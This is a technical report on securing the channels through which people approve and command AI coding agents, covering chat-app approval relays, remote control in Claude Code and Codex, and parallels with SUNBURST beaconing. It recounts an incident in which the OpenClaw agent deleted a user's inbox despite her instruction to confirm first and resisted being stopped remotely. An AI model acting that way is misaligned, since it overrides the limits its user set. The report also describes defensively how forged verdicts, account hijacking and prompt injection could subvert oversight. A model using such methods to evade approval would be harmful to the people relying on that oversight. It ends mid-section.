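# Security of the approval and remote-control channels for AI agents

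## What an oversight channel is and what it must guarantee

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop and executes the tool calls the model returns. A tool call is a structured request for one action, such as reading a file, sending an email or installing a package. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on the servers between agents and models, describes a cycle in which the program lists the available tools, the model replies with a tool call, and the program executes the call and returns the result to the model for the next round. A coding agent's tools run on the developer's machine, so anything the agent executes runs with the developer's authority.

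Agents are attractive because nobody has to watch every step, but most people still want a say before an agent does something expensive or hard to undo. They usually get it through a permission prompt, an on-screen question that pauses one tool call until a person answers. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the prompt shows a short description of the action and the exact command. The person can answer yes, no, or yes and don't ask again for commands of that kind.

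An oversight channel is everything that carries requests from an agent to a human and carries answers or commands back. If the person is at the same computer as the agent, these messages never leave it. If the person is somewhere else, the messages have to cross a network, which requires apps, accounts and servers. Attackers can hijack the channel as they hijack other software, and one who succeeds can approve the agent's requests without having to compromise the model or the agent.

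### One request, from laptop to phone and back

Suppose a company is moving its web shop to a new server. An agent on an employee's laptop has copied the files and tested the result. The remaining step is to change the company's DNS record, which directs its web traffic to a particular server. The approver, the person whose answer the system will accept, is on a train with a phone.

A DNS change of a few characters can take a business offline. In October 2025, Amazon's automation emptied the DNS record for a regional address of its database service DynamoDB. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, connections began to fail at 11:48 pm. Engineers traced the fault to DNS by 12:38 am and restored the records by 2:25 am, but resulting failures in other services lasted until 2:20 that afternoon. No AI agent or attacker was involved. For the web shop, a mistaken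 entry would send customers to a dead server, and a malicious one would send them to someone else's.

The agent produces a tool call that sets the record to the new server's address. The call goes first to the gate, a component outside the model that holds an action until someone decides whether to allow it, then runs or refuses it. The gate's rules list which actions may pass without approval, and a DNS change is not among them. Keeping the gate outside the model matters because instructions to the model affect only what the model attempts. Anthropic's documentation makes this point about Claude Code, which enforces the permission rules itself. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide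 when an action needs approval. The gate also has to be the only way for the agent to carry out such actions. If the agent can read the DNS provider's password from a file and use it, it can change the record without going through the gate.

Next the gate writes a request and sends it to a relay server, which both the laptop and the phone connect to over the internet. The relay server looks up the approver's account and forwards the request to the device where that account is signed in. An app on the phone displays the request as text, and this screen is the only part of the process the approver sees. The approver reads the name of the record and the proposed address, recognizes the new server, and taps "allow".

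The app sends this answer, called the verdict, with some proof that it comes from the approver's account or phone, and the relay server passes both to the laptop. The gate matches the verdict to the waiting request, checks the proof, updates the record and returns the result to the agent, which then continues. Software that forwards the request to another device and returns the verdict is called an approval relay, and several agent products already include one.

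### Requests, verdicts and commands

Three kinds of message pass along this route, and they differ in how much damage a forged one can do. A request goes from the gate to the approver. A forged request can waste the approver's attention or mislead them, but it authorizes nothing until someone answers it. A verdict goes the other way and settles one request, so a forged verdict lets through one action. A command also comes from the human side, but it doesn't respond to a request. It stops the agent, gives it new work or reconfigures it, for instance by changing which actions need approval. A forged reconfiguration command can let every later action through without a verdict.

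Commands usually come from the control plane, the servers and accounts people use to configure, command and stop agents or machines. In the example, the control plane includes the relay server, the approver's account and whatever console the company uses to set the gate's rules. A small company may run all of it from one login.

Real products don't always separate verdicts from commands. The "don't ask again" answer in Claude Code allows the current action and also writes a new rule for the gate, which for shell commands applies to future sessions in the same project. Anthropic limits the danger by offering that answer only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. Claude Code can also take messages from Telegram, Discord or iMessage and, where the link supports it, send permission prompts through the same chat. Anthropic warns that anyone who can reply there can approve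 or deny tool use. So if the owner adds a colleague to let them ask the agent questions, that colleague can also approve its actions.

### Five guarantees

For the tap on the train to mean what the company thinks it means, five things have to hold:

1. The approver is who the system thinks it is.
2. The request on the screen is the action that will run.
3. The verdict binds to that action and is still fresh when the gate uses it.
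4. The people in charge can cut the channel off quickly.
5. Silence does not count as consent.

No system checks a person's identity directly. NIST, the US standards institute, bases authentication on proof that someone possesses a secret, such as a password or a one-time code. The gate can therefore verify only that someone holding the approver's secret tapped "allow", so the guarantee depends on how hard that secret is to steal or copy.

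Banks had to solve the display problem years ago, and the solution is now part of the law on online payments. Article 5 of *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, an EU rule that the United Kingdom has kept, requires the payment provider to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code that authorizes the payment must be specific to both, and the provider may accept it only for the original amount and payee. This is called dynamic linking. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the rule does not prescribe a technique. For the web shop, the name of the record and the new address would take the place of the payee and the amount. Agent approvals are somewhat harder, though, because a payment has two fields that anybody can read, while a tool call may contain a page of code. Displaying that code accurately gives little protection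 if the approver cannot follow it.

Tying a verdict to one exact action is called binding. Without it, a "yes" to the new server's address could be used to approve a different address. A verdict must also be fresh, because even a correctly bound one can become outdated. The Australian Signals Directorate describes systems that check permission only at startup, which leaves a stale "allow" for an attacker to exploit later. The Amazon outage shows the same weakness without an attacker. Before it began, one of the programs that write DNS records checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but it was then unusually delayed. By the time it wrote the record, the check was out of date, and the old plan overwrote a newer one. Moments later, a clean-up process deleted the old plan and with it every address in the record. AWS needed human operators to repair the damage. Similarly, if the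 approver on the train says yes at two o'clock, the laptop loses its connection, and a colleague moves the shop somewhere else at four, a gate that applies the approval at five will undo the colleague's work.

Cutting off the channel means stopping the agent and revoking the authority of any account or phone that an unauthorized person controls. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that PC Gamer reproduced, and she ran to the computer to end it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails and mentions repeated attempts to stop the agent remotely. Her rule about confirming was evidently an instruction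 to the model that no gate enforced, and the stop command, which had to work, failed from her phone.

The most common outcome of an approval request is no response, since approvers' phones run out of battery or lose signal. A gate that fails closed refuses the action when no valid verdict arrives. Claude Code comes close to this. Anthropic says that the session pauses until the person responds and, on its security page, that a command matching no rule needs manual approval by default.

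The gate should fail closed partly because of attackers. Blocking a message is easier than forging one, so if a timeout counted as approval, anyone able to jam the approver's phone could get the DNS change approved. When the gate fails closed, jamming only delays the change. Stop commands have the opposite problem, because an agent that never receives one keeps running. Failing closed also causes idle time, which tempts people to turn the prompts off.

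### Who might attack

The most familiar threat is an outsider with a stolen account. Many services accept a bearer token, a digital credential that works for whoever holds it, without checking who that is. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that attackers steal such credentials when organizations leave them unchanged for long periods, share them among agents or protect them badly. A thief with the approver's account can answer the DNS request, and one with an administrator's account in the control plane can change the gate's rules without waiting for a request. The remedy is to require something a thief cannot copy remotely, such as a cryptographic key on an enrolled device, a phone or computer the company registered in advance. Credentials that expire soon also limit how long a thief can use a stolen one.

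Encryption protects each connection from eavesdroppers, but whoever controls a relay server that decrypts messages before passing them on can read and change them. The best evidence on this comes from a related business, commercial relays that resell access to AI models. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 of them in *What the Middleman Delivers*. Four returned tool calls when the request had disabled tools, but this did not recur in a second round. The team confirmed no planted content in 3,332 responses and accused no provider of malice. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites other researchers who did find malicious relays in real use. How common those are is unclear.

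An approval relay that handles readable messages is in the same position. Whoever runs or breaks into it could show the approver one address and give the gate a verdict for another. To prevent this, the gate itself must check that the verdict came from the phone and covers this exact action. If the phone signs the verdict with a key that the relay server never holds, the server can still delay or discard messages, but it cannot forge a "yes".

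The last attacker works through the agent. Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as instructions. For example, planted text on a web page about the new server might lead the agent to propose the wrong address, even though the account is genuine, the relay server is uncompromised and the signature is valid. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The agent failed to separate information from instructions, and no reliable fix for that exists. The channel's remaining defence is to show the approver the address taken directly from the tool call, because the agent's summary may repeat the attacker's false claims. This works only if the approver knows the correct address.

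### Why the channel is worth attacking

An attacker who takes over the oversight channel gets whatever the agent can reach, which may include the source code, customer database and mail as well as the DNS records that a stolen DNS provider password would give them. The takeover is also harder to spot than a stolen password. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker misuses a purchasing agent to alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity. A forged verdict would similarly be logged under the approver's name.

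An oversight channel is worth more to an attacker when more machines sit behind one control plane, as takeovers of remote management servers have already shown. Securing the channel better helps, but so does limiting what it can control. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which, taken literally, would bar the web shop's agent from DNS. A company that finds this too strict can still set a limit in the gate, which might let the agent point the shop at servers on a short list and refuse every other address, even if an approval arrives.

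## How an approval request reaches a phone and comes back

Claude Code gained an approval relay in March 2026, so an agent that reaches a permission prompt no longer has to wait for its owner to return. The release notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.81*, describe the relay in one line, but the documentation now has enough detail to trace a request to the phone and back.

The relay runs through chat apps. Anthropic's *Channels reference* describes a small program that runs on the same machine as Claude Code and passes messages between the agent and an outside service. Anthropic calls this program a channel, but this report calls it a "chat plugin" because it is only one part of an oversight channel. It is an MCP server, meaning it follows the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to AI agents. Plugins exist for Telegram, Discord and iMessage. The Telegram and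 Discord plugins regularly check the chat company's servers for new messages, so the machine needs no public address. The iMessage plugin reads the message database on a Mac. A plugin that can both send and receive may also declare that it handles permission prompts. The feature is still a research preview.

### Connecting a chat account

Suppose the web shop's approver wants to receive prompts in Telegram. Before leaving for the train, they create a bot (an automated Telegram account), give its token to the plugin, and message the bot from their own account. The bot replies with a pairing code, which the approver accepts in the Claude Code session on the laptop. According to Anthropic's *Push events into a running session with channels*, this adds the account's sender ID to an allowlist, and the plugin silently drops messages from everyone else. A stranger who finds the bot before the owner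 restricts access can also get a code, but someone at the laptop would have to accept it.

Anthropic tells plugin developers to check the sender rather than the chat room. The two checks are equivalent in a private conversation, but in a group, checking the room would admit every member, including people who joined after the approver set up the bot. Any of them could then give the agent instructions or answer its permission prompts. Some agents offer open access as a setting. OpenClaw requires pairing by default, but its documentation warns that the open setting admits any Telegram account that finds or guesses the bot's username.

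iMessage skips the pairing step for the owner. A message that the owner sends to themselves passes automatically, from any device signed in to their Apple account. This is convenient, and it means that an old iPad in a drawer may be able to command the agent.

The owner must also name the plugin when starting each session, and on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans no plugin works until an administrator enables the feature. The release that introduced the relay also closed a gap in that administrator control for organizations that had no other central settings. Since version 2.1.234, released in August 2026, Claude Code has sent permission requests only to plugins registered in this way for the current session, so other MCP servers connected to the agent can no longer receive them.

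### One question on two screens

When the agent asks to change the DNS record, Claude Code opens its usual dialog on the laptop. Anthropic describes what happens next in four steps:

1. Claude Code generates a short request ID and passes it to the plugin, with a description of the call and a preview of its arguments.
2. The plugin posts the request and the ID in the Telegram chat.
3. The approver replies "yes" or "no" followed by the ID.
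4. The plugin converts this message to a verdict. Claude Code compares the ID with those of its open requests and discards the verdict if none matches.

Ordinary code in the plugin, not the model, reads the answer. It looks for a yes or no followed by an ID and sends that to Claude Code as a verdict, so the text never enters the model's conversation. If the approver types "approve it" without the ID, the plugin treats the message as normal chat. The dialog on the laptop then stays open, even if the model reads the message and agrees with it. Anthropic applies the same separation in other parts of the product. Under its July 2026 changes, a message from another agent never counts as the user's approval, and notices from background tasks state that no human has answered anything. Anthropic made the second change because approvals that nobody had given were appearing in the transcript.

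The approver can answer from either the laptop or the phone, and Claude Code takes whichever answer comes first and closes the other prompt. Waiting for both answers would stall the agent whenever the approver is away from the laptop, which is when the relay is needed. But the relay also adds another way to approve a request without adding another check. Anyone who can use either the terminal or the chat account can approve the DNS change, and a "no" sent from the train has no effect if someone typed "yes" at the laptop a second earlier. A company that wants two people to agree has to enforce that somewhere else.

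Claude Code never relays the dialogs that ask whether to trust a project or use a new MCP server. They appear only in the local terminal. Anthropic's documentation doesn't explain the restriction, but there are good reasons for it. A verdict from the phone covers only one tool call, so the phone doesn't offer the terminal's "don't ask again" option. Trusting a project or accepting a server changes what the agent can load and use from then on, which makes it closer to a reconfiguration command than to a verdict. Chat plugins are also MCP servers, so if the relay carried consent dialogs, someone who stole one chat account might be able to approve a second route into the session. The restriction causes little inconvenience, because Claude Code asks these questions when someone first starts a session in the project, and that person is normally at the keyboard.

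### What five letters can do

The request ID consists of five random letters, never including "l", presumably because it is easy to confuse with a capital I or the digit 1. That leaves 25 choices for each position:

25⁵ = 9,765,625 possible IDs

A single blind guess at the ID of one open request therefore succeeds about once in ten million tries. Accidental repeats within a session are much more likely, since every new ID could match any of the earlier ones. Among *n* prompts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/9,765,625. For 100 prompts that gives

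4,950 / 9,765,625 ≈ 0.0005

or about 0.05%, roughly one session in 2,000. The chance reaches about 5% at 1,000 prompts and one half at around 3,700. Few people will answer that many prompts in one session, but a relay with many users will produce repeats now and then.

Without a further rule, a repeated ID could lead to the wrong action being approved. Suppose the approver says yes to a harmless file edit, and Telegram delivers the message late. If the DNS request happened to have the same ID, the old "yes" could approve it. Anthropic prevents this by refusing every chat verdict that carries a repeated ID. The approver then has to answer at the terminal, which may mean waiting until the train arrives. A similar fault existed in Claude Code's editor integration, where an earlier input could answer a new prompt. Version 2.1.234 fixed it, as Ishikawa (2026) reported in *Claude Code v2.1.234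 Major Updates* for the Japanese cloud company Classmethod.

The ID only matches each answer to its question. The plugin posts it in the chat, where anyone who can read the conversation can copy it, so a reply with the right ID doesn't prove who sent it. The verdict that the plugin passes to Claude Code has only two fields, the ID and "allow" or "deny", with no name or signature. Claude Code relies entirely on the plugin to check the sender, and it has no way to detect whether the plugin checks carefully or not at all. This is why Anthropic tells developers to offer the relay only if their plugin authenticates the sender.

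Even a system that knows who is writing has to check whether that person may approve requests. OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, did not always do this. Before version 2026.2.2, a chat command could settle approval requests without a check that the client had permission to approve them. NIST (2026) lists this flaw as CVE-2026-28473, using the standard numbering for publicly reported security flaws. A longer request ID would not have helped, because the answers already went to the right requests and OpenClaw failed to check whether the sender was allowed to give them. OpenClaw has since tightened chat approvals further, including by enforcing the configured approval owners in Microsoft Teams and keeping each request on the chat account it belongs to.

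### What the approver gets to read

Even a verdict on the right request gives little protection if the approver couldn't see what the request was. Until July 2026, Claude Code cut the preview of the arguments to 200 UTF-16 units, about 200 ordinary characters, and put an ellipsis at the end. A DNS change fits in that space, but if a longer script copied files, ran tests and changed the DNS record in its last line, the approver would have seen only the harmless beginning.

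Version 2.1.211, released on 15 July, relays text of up to 3,500 characters in full. For longer text, the phone shows the beginning and the end, with a marker between them giving the number of missing characters. The limit applies separately to each main field of the arguments, so a long field no longer crowds out a short one. Showing the end protects against a dangerous last line, but dangerous text can still be hidden in the middle. Someone who sees the marker has not read the whole request and would do better to open it on the laptop. On 30 October, Anthropic adopted a stricter rule for Claude Code's list of recently blocked actions, where a person can no longer approve a call they can't read in full, even if the only reason is that the terminal window is too short. Anthropic describes no such rule for the relay, where a "yes" to a shortened request counts like any other.

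The July release also dealt with characters that can make text misleading. Some Unicode characters reverse the direction of text, which Arabic and Hebrew need but which can also make a command read in the wrong order. Others are invisible, and some closely resemble quotation marks or angle brackets, so they can make one part of a message look as if it belongs to another. Ishikawa (2026), in *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.211*, describes the earlier behaviour as a vulnerability that allowed someone to spoof the appearance of approval messages. Claude Code now neutralizes these characters before the text leaves the laptop. It also reduces every run of spaces or other blank characters to a single space, so blank space can't push part of a command out of view. However, this removes a script's layout and makes it harder to read on a small screen. In August, Anthropic fixed a similar weakness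 in the dialog on the laptop (Anthropic, 2026).

The third change concerns secrets. A tool call may contain an API key, and forwarding it to Telegram puts a copy of that key in the chat history on every device where the approver is signed in. Anthropic says that from version 2.1.234 the relay replaces recognizable credentials with a "redacted" label. But masking can also hide what the approver is being asked to approve. According to Ishikawa, the release stopped masking from hiding commands, file paths and destinations. Claude Code now never masks a stretch of text containing characters used in shell commands, paths or web addresses. It also doesn't mask secrets that lack a recognizable prefix or contain spaces or line breaks, such as a private key in its usual format. Anthropic has evidently decided that leaking an occasional secret to the chat is better than asking someone to approve a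 command they can't see. That seems right for an approval message, but people can't rely on the mask to keep secrets out of Telegram.

All of these protections depend on the version of Claude Code on the laptop. If a company has one machine running the current version and another running a version from June, it will receive cleaned text from the first and raw text from the second, perhaps in the same chat. Anthropic therefore advises plugin developers to treat the text as untrusted unless they control every installation. Even correctly displayed text can mislead, because the description of a command may be wrong.

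### A standard for asking on a second device

Identity providers, which handle logins for other services, faced much of this problem before coding agents existed. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (CIBA), by Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), is an OpenID Foundation standard for authenticating a person and asking for their consent on a separate device. It gives the example of a bank teller who needs to confirm that the person at the counter is the customer. The teller's computer sends the customer's identifier to the identity provider. The provider returns a request ID and an expiry time, contacts the customer's phone, authenticates the customer there and asks for consent. If the customer agrees, the bank receives tokens that prove the login and grant the agreed access.

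CIBA's request ID must contain at least 128 bits of randomness, while Claude Code's five-letter ID contains about 23. This gap is less serious than it looks, because the approver has to type Claude Code's ID on a phone, whereas a CIBA ID passes between computers, which can easily handle long strings, and the bank uses it to collect tokens. CIBA also protects its ID in ways the relay does not. The provider must verify that it issued the ID to the client presenting it, and the ID stops working once the client has exchanged it for tokens. The ID also expires, after 120 seconds in the standard's sample response. Claude Code's session waits until someone responds, and Anthropic's documentation mentions no time limit for the remote request. An approver could therefore answer a DNS request hours after the reason for it has gone.

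CIBA's binding message is a short text that appears on both devices so that the customer can tell that the request on the phone belongs to the transaction at the counter. The standard's example is "W4SCT", which the customer compares but doesn't have to type. The message is optional in the base standard, but ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, makes it mandatory in its own version and uses it to state in plain language what the request is for. CIBA also allows for a user code, a secret that the customer must give before the provider will send anything to their phone. This stops a stranger who knows the customer's phone number from bombarding them with requests.

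Once the person has answered, CIBA offers three ways to deliver the result:

- In poll mode, the client keeps asking the provider whether there is an answer, by default no more than once every five seconds.
- In ping mode, the provider sends a notice that the result is ready, and the client collects it.
- In push mode, the provider sends the result itself to an address that the client registered earlier.

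Polling is slower but doesn't need a publicly reachable address, and the Telegram and Discord plugins fetch replies in much the same way. Push saves a step, but the client no longer has to prove its identity to collect the tokens. Fernandez and colleagues therefore require the provider to include the request ID and a fingerprint of each token in a signed message, which lets the client detect tampering. They also warn providers to check that the registered address belongs to the client, since otherwise the result goes to someone else.

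CIBA provides much better evidence than the chat relay of who answered, because the identity provider authenticates the person as part of the request. It provides weaker evidence than the relay of what they agreed to. The binding message should be short and use a limited set of characters, so it has no room for a script. The resulting token typically grants a category of access, such as reading an email address, and wouldn't by itself limit an agent to one new DNS value. The standard allows additional fields, and an agent version would need one for the exact action. Claude Code's relay shows most of the action and holds it until the answer comes, but its evidence of identity is only as good as a chat login.

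### Trusting the chat company

With the Telegram plugin, Telegram becomes the relay server for the company's approvals. Its servers handle the bot's messages in readable form, so it can see each request, including any secrets that the masking missed. Like any relay server that can read messages, it could also alter a request or forge an answer, here by attaching the approver's sender ID to a reply they never wrote. The plugin would accept that reply because it has no independent way to check it. There is no sign that Telegram or Discord has done this to an agent's owner, and a large chat company has little reason to tamper with an approval for one web shop's DNS record. But the approval still depends on the chat company's employees, its security and its response to government orders, and the chat company never agreed to act as a security service for software agents.

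Account theft is a more likely problem. Anyone who gets into the approver's Telegram account can answer as the approver, whether they got in through a stolen phone, a forgotten session on another computer or the company's account-recovery process. The allowlist doesn't help, because the message comes from an account on the list. A business may require hardware keys for its DNS provider and then let a chat account with much weaker protection approve changes there. Registered phones that sign each verdict with their own key would remove that weakness, but the chat relay doesn't use them.

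The bot token also needs protection, because it is a bearer token and the plugin saves it in a file on the laptop. A thief who copied it could run the bot and send the approver false requests, but could not make a reply appear to come from the approver's account. An outage at the chat company does less harm, because the agent waits for an answer and anyone at the laptop can still respond.

iMessage involves no bot token and no separate bot service, but it has a cost of its own. To read the message database, the plugin needs the Mac's Full Disk Access permission, and the owner grants that to the terminal application from which the plugin starts. Other programs launched from the same terminal get the access too, and these can include commands that the agent runs. In setting up a way to supervise the agent, the owner may end up giving it access to years of private messages.

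A developer who uses Telegram to approve edits to a test project loses little if someone takes over the account, since version control can undo the edits, but approving a DNS change for a live shop this way is riskier. One option is to use chat only for conversation, as NVIDIA does in NemoClaw, its system for running OpenClaw in a restricted environment. The owner can give the agent tasks through Telegram, but requests to contact an unlisted host appear on a separate operator screen. Claude Code users who don't want remote approvals can choose a setting that Anthropic added on 6 November 2026. It denies any call that would otherwise wait for a person and lets the agent continue with its other work. The web shop's agent could then finish everything except the DNS change and leave that until the approver is back at the laptop.

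## How an agent behind a firewall receives remote commands

Claude Code has a second route to the phone, called Remote Control, which uses Anthropic's own app instead of Telegram. It shows the whole session, so the approver on the train can follow and redirect the work as well as answer questions.

Office firewalls and home routers normally refuse connections that start outside, so a phone on a mobile network can't connect directly to the laptop. The owner could open a port, a numbered entrance where a program accepts outside connections, but then anyone on the internet could try to connect to it. With outbound polling, which the Telegram plugin also uses, the laptop repeatedly contacts a server to check for commands, and the server puts any waiting message in its reply. The firewall lets the reply in because the laptop started the connection. Web pages reach a browser in the same way, so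 polling usually works without any change to the network.

### Claude Code Remote Control

Suppose the approver turns on Remote Control before leaving for the train. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then registers the session with the Anthropic API, which it also uses to reach the model, and polls the API for work over HTTPS. The laptop never opens an inbound port. On the train, the approver opens the Claude app, or claude.ai in a browser, and picks the session from a list. Anthropic's server acts as the relay server, passing messages between the phone and the laptop over a streaming connection that stays open so that messages don't have to wait for the next poll.

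Besides answering the DNS request, the phone can send instructions, stop background tasks, switch the model and change some settings. A thief who gets into the account can therefore give the agent commands as well as answer its requests.

Anthropic allows plugin management only in the local terminal. A line that would run directly as a shell command if typed at the laptop reaches the model as an ordinary message if sent from the phone, so any resulting command still has to pass the approval gate. This protection is limited because someone who has taken over the account can request an action and then approve it. Anthropic's optional Trusted Devices setting makes that harder by requiring an enrolled device and a recent sign-in.

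A shared project's settings file can turn off automatic connection in Claude Code but can't turn it on. If it could, anyone able to add a file to the project could put its developers' sessions online without asking them, although each session would still appear only in that developer's account.

### What stays on the laptop

The agent's process, files and tools all stay on the laptop, so the session pauses when the laptop goes to sleep. The approver can get the DNS record changed without Anthropic's relay having a copy of the web shop or the DNS provider's password.

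While Remote Control is connected, Anthropic stores the conversation transcript on its servers, including the user's messages, the model's replies and the tool activity. This keeps the devices in sync and lets a session reconnect after the network drops. If the agent has read a customer list, parts of that list may therefore end up in the stored transcript. The model runs on a server and would receive the same text without Remote Control, but the feature changes how long a copy is kept. Organizations can't enable it if they have arranged for Anthropic to retain none of their data or if they use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

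The connection relies on several short-lived credentials, each with a single purpose and its own expiry. Anthropic says this limits the damage if one is stolen. A stolen Telegram bot token, by contrast, works until the owner replaces it. Anthropic also issues long-lived tokens for automated jobs, but they can only be used for model requests. If one leaks from a build server, whoever finds it can't use it to access anyone's laptop.

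Short-lived credentials don't protect against someone who can sign in as the approver, because the service will issue that person new ones. They don't limit what the relay can do either, because Anthropic's server, like Telegram's, handles the messages in readable form.

### Codex on a phone

OpenAI has built a very similar feature for Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026) announced phone control in May as a preview in the ChatGPT app. The feature became generally available for Mac and Windows computers on 25 June, according to the release note in Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026).

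The owner starts the setup on the computer, which displays a QR code for the phone to scan. OpenAI's *Remote connections* tells users to sign in to the same account and workspace on both devices and to complete any extra login steps the workspace requires. In a company, an administrator may first have to allow remote control. OpenAI's *Working on your phone*, a later guide, says users can keep using the connection after pairing the devices once.

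It is hard to tell how much someone who stole only the ChatGPT account could do. OpenAI's pairing looks stricter than Anthropic's default, which lets any browser signed in to the account open a session. But OpenAI also says that its relay syncs session state wherever the owner is signed in, and that another computer on the account can add the host from its own settings.

Files, credentials and permissions stay on the computer that runs Codex, while screenshots, terminal output and approval requests travel to the phone. If that computer is working on a remote server, the phone still connects to the computer, but the approved command runs on the server. An attacker with a stolen phone login could therefore reach machines that the phone never contacts.

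OpenAI says its relay keeps machines reachable without exposing them directly to the public internet. *Codex CLI Remote Control and Mobile Pairing* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the connection as a WebSocket, which stays open and carries messages both ways. Since version 0.136, Codex CLI has used short-lived server tokens for this connection instead of long-lived ChatGPT access tokens, so a token stolen from one remote session exposes less. OpenAI and Anthropic both route the connection through their own relays and use credentials that soon expire.

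### Administration tools and malware do the same

System administrators have worked this way for years. A remote administration tool lets technicians manage many computers from one console, usually through a small program on each computer, also called an agent. According to Kaseya's *Firewall Ports*, part of the documentation for one such tool, the agents start the connections to the Kaseya server, by default on port 5721.

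Malware often receives commands this way too. Security engineers call its regular contact with its controller a beacon. The infected machine calls a server, collects any command, runs it and returns the result. A Kaseya agent and a Claude Code session under Remote Control follow the same cycle. They differ from malware in who controls the server and whether the machine's owner agreed to the arrangement, and neither is apparent from the direction of the connection.

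### SUNBURST

In 2020, thousands of organizations installed updates that contained a beacon. The updates were for Orion, a platform for monitoring computer networks sold by SolarWinds. Attackers had broken into the system that builds Orion from its source code and added the malware now known as SUNBURST to the finished product, leaving the stored source code unchanged. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers tested the method in October 2019 and distributed infected updates from March to June 2020. The United States has attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

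News stories often gave the number of victims as 18,000. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* explains that up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version. Some of them never installed it. Others put it on a server without internet access, where SUNBURST couldn't reach its controller. The number of installations was therefore lower than 18,000, though SolarWinds gives no exact figure. Using a sample of DNS data, the company estimates that fewer than 100 customers had servers that communicated with the attackers' control server. As a share of downloads, that is at most

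100 / 18,000 ≈ 0.56%

or about one in 180. SolarWinds had an obvious interest in a low number, but the US government had already come to a similar view. CISA's *Joint Statement* (2021), issued that January with the FBI and other agencies, says that attackers pursued "a much smaller number" of the roughly 18,000 affected customers. Investigators had by then identified fewer than ten federal agencies among them.

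The small share isn't very reassuring, since SolarWinds interprets it as a sign of a highly targeted attack. Polling suits such an attack because infected machines contact their controller, who can then choose which ones to pursue.

Defenders later used the same channel to shut SUNBURST down. KrebsOnSecurity (2020), a security news site, reported that Microsoft had apparently gained control of a domain that infected servers contacted. The security firm FireEye had found that, under certain conditions, SUNBURST would terminate itself if a DNS lookup of that domain returned particular addresses. FireEye worked with Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy to make the lookup return such an address. This stopped the copies that still contacted the domain, without anyone having to log in to the infected servers. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, dates the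 takeover to 15 December. Its own logs contain lookups of the domain from April to November, with a peak in July.

FireEye warned that the off switch would not remove the attackers from networks where they had installed other backdoors, which they had done quickly in the intrusions it had seen. The switch therefore worked best for the thousands of organizations the attackers had ignored, while those they had pursued still had to find and remove everything else.

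The defenders changed the answer to a DNS lookup, and software in many separate networks acted on it, so they didn't need to break into the attackers' server. An attacker who gained control of the domain name that a legitimate agent contacts could cause a lot of harm in the same way. HTTPS offers some protection, since the laptop checks the server's certificate, but someone with full control of a domain can usually obtain a valid certificate for it. In a stronger design, each command is signed, and the machine checks the signature with a key it already holds. The vendor also needs to guard its domain registration as carefully as its code.

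Control of an account can be just as useful to an attacker. With a remote administration tool, an attacker who steals one technician's login may be able to command every computer the company manages. Claude Code's remote sessions belong to individual accounts, so a stolen login gives access to only one person's machines, but an attacker who controls the relay could reach every user's machines.

### When the address belongs to an AI company

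A defender who had listed the few outside servers that Orion needed could have noticed SUNBURST's domain, because it wasn't on the list. The SesameOp malware was harder to judge by its destination. Microsoft's incident responders discovered it in July 2025 in a network where the attackers had been present for several months, apparently to spy. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025), published that November, reports that the malware used OpenAI's Assistants API as its relay. The API let developers build AI assistants and store messages for them. The attackers left commands there and collected the results, without using an AI model.

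Microsoft says that SesameOp exploited no vulnerability or misconfiguration. OpenAI's service worked as designed, storing and returning messages for an account holder. OpenAI disabled the account and API key that it believed the attackers had used, which cut them off from that relay, much as the domain takeover had cut off SUNBURST. OpenAI also scheduled the API for retirement in August 2026, but an attacker could misuse other services that store messages for their customers.

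In a company where developers use Codex, connections to OpenAI are routine, so a defender can't tell from the destination address alone whether a connection comes from an approved agent, an employee's private experiment or malware. Companies that want to allow Claude Code but forbid access from phones have a similar problem with Remote Control. Claude Code and Remote Control both use the Anthropic API, so a firewall rule that blocked the API's address would block Claude Code altogether.

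A better starting point is an inventory of permitted agents, the machines they run on and the accounts they use. The defender can then compare it with the programs that opened each connection. Microsoft's advice on SesameOp includes a search that lists the programs connecting to OpenAI's API, with the number of devices and days for each. Codex on a developer's laptop would be expected, but a connection from a payroll server where nobody has approved an agent would need an explanation.

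Knowing which program made a connection isn't enough either. SUNBURST ran inside Orion, an approved product, on servers where Orion belonged, but it connected to a suspicious destination. The defender has to consider program and destination together and, where possible, allow each server only the connections it needs. SolarWinds' account of the servers without internet access is good evidence for limiting connections, since those servers had the malware but the attackers had no way to command it.

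Central policy determines which remote features people may use. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, Remote Control is off until an owner enables it. An administrator can also disable it on a particular computer however the user is signed in, even with a personal subscription. If Claude Code can't fetch the organization's policy and has no saved copy, it keeps Remote Control off. If the organization withdraws permission during a session, Claude Code disconnects the session, though perhaps not immediately. These settings govern only Anthropic's own feature. An employee could install another program that connects Claude Code to a phone, which is one more reason to keep the inventory.

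### Does "no open ports" mean safe?

Vendors often mention that their remote features need no open ports. Anthropic does so in its security documentation. OpenChamber is another tool for reaching an agent from a phone, and its guide, *Connect a Device*, says "there are no ports to open and no addresses to type".

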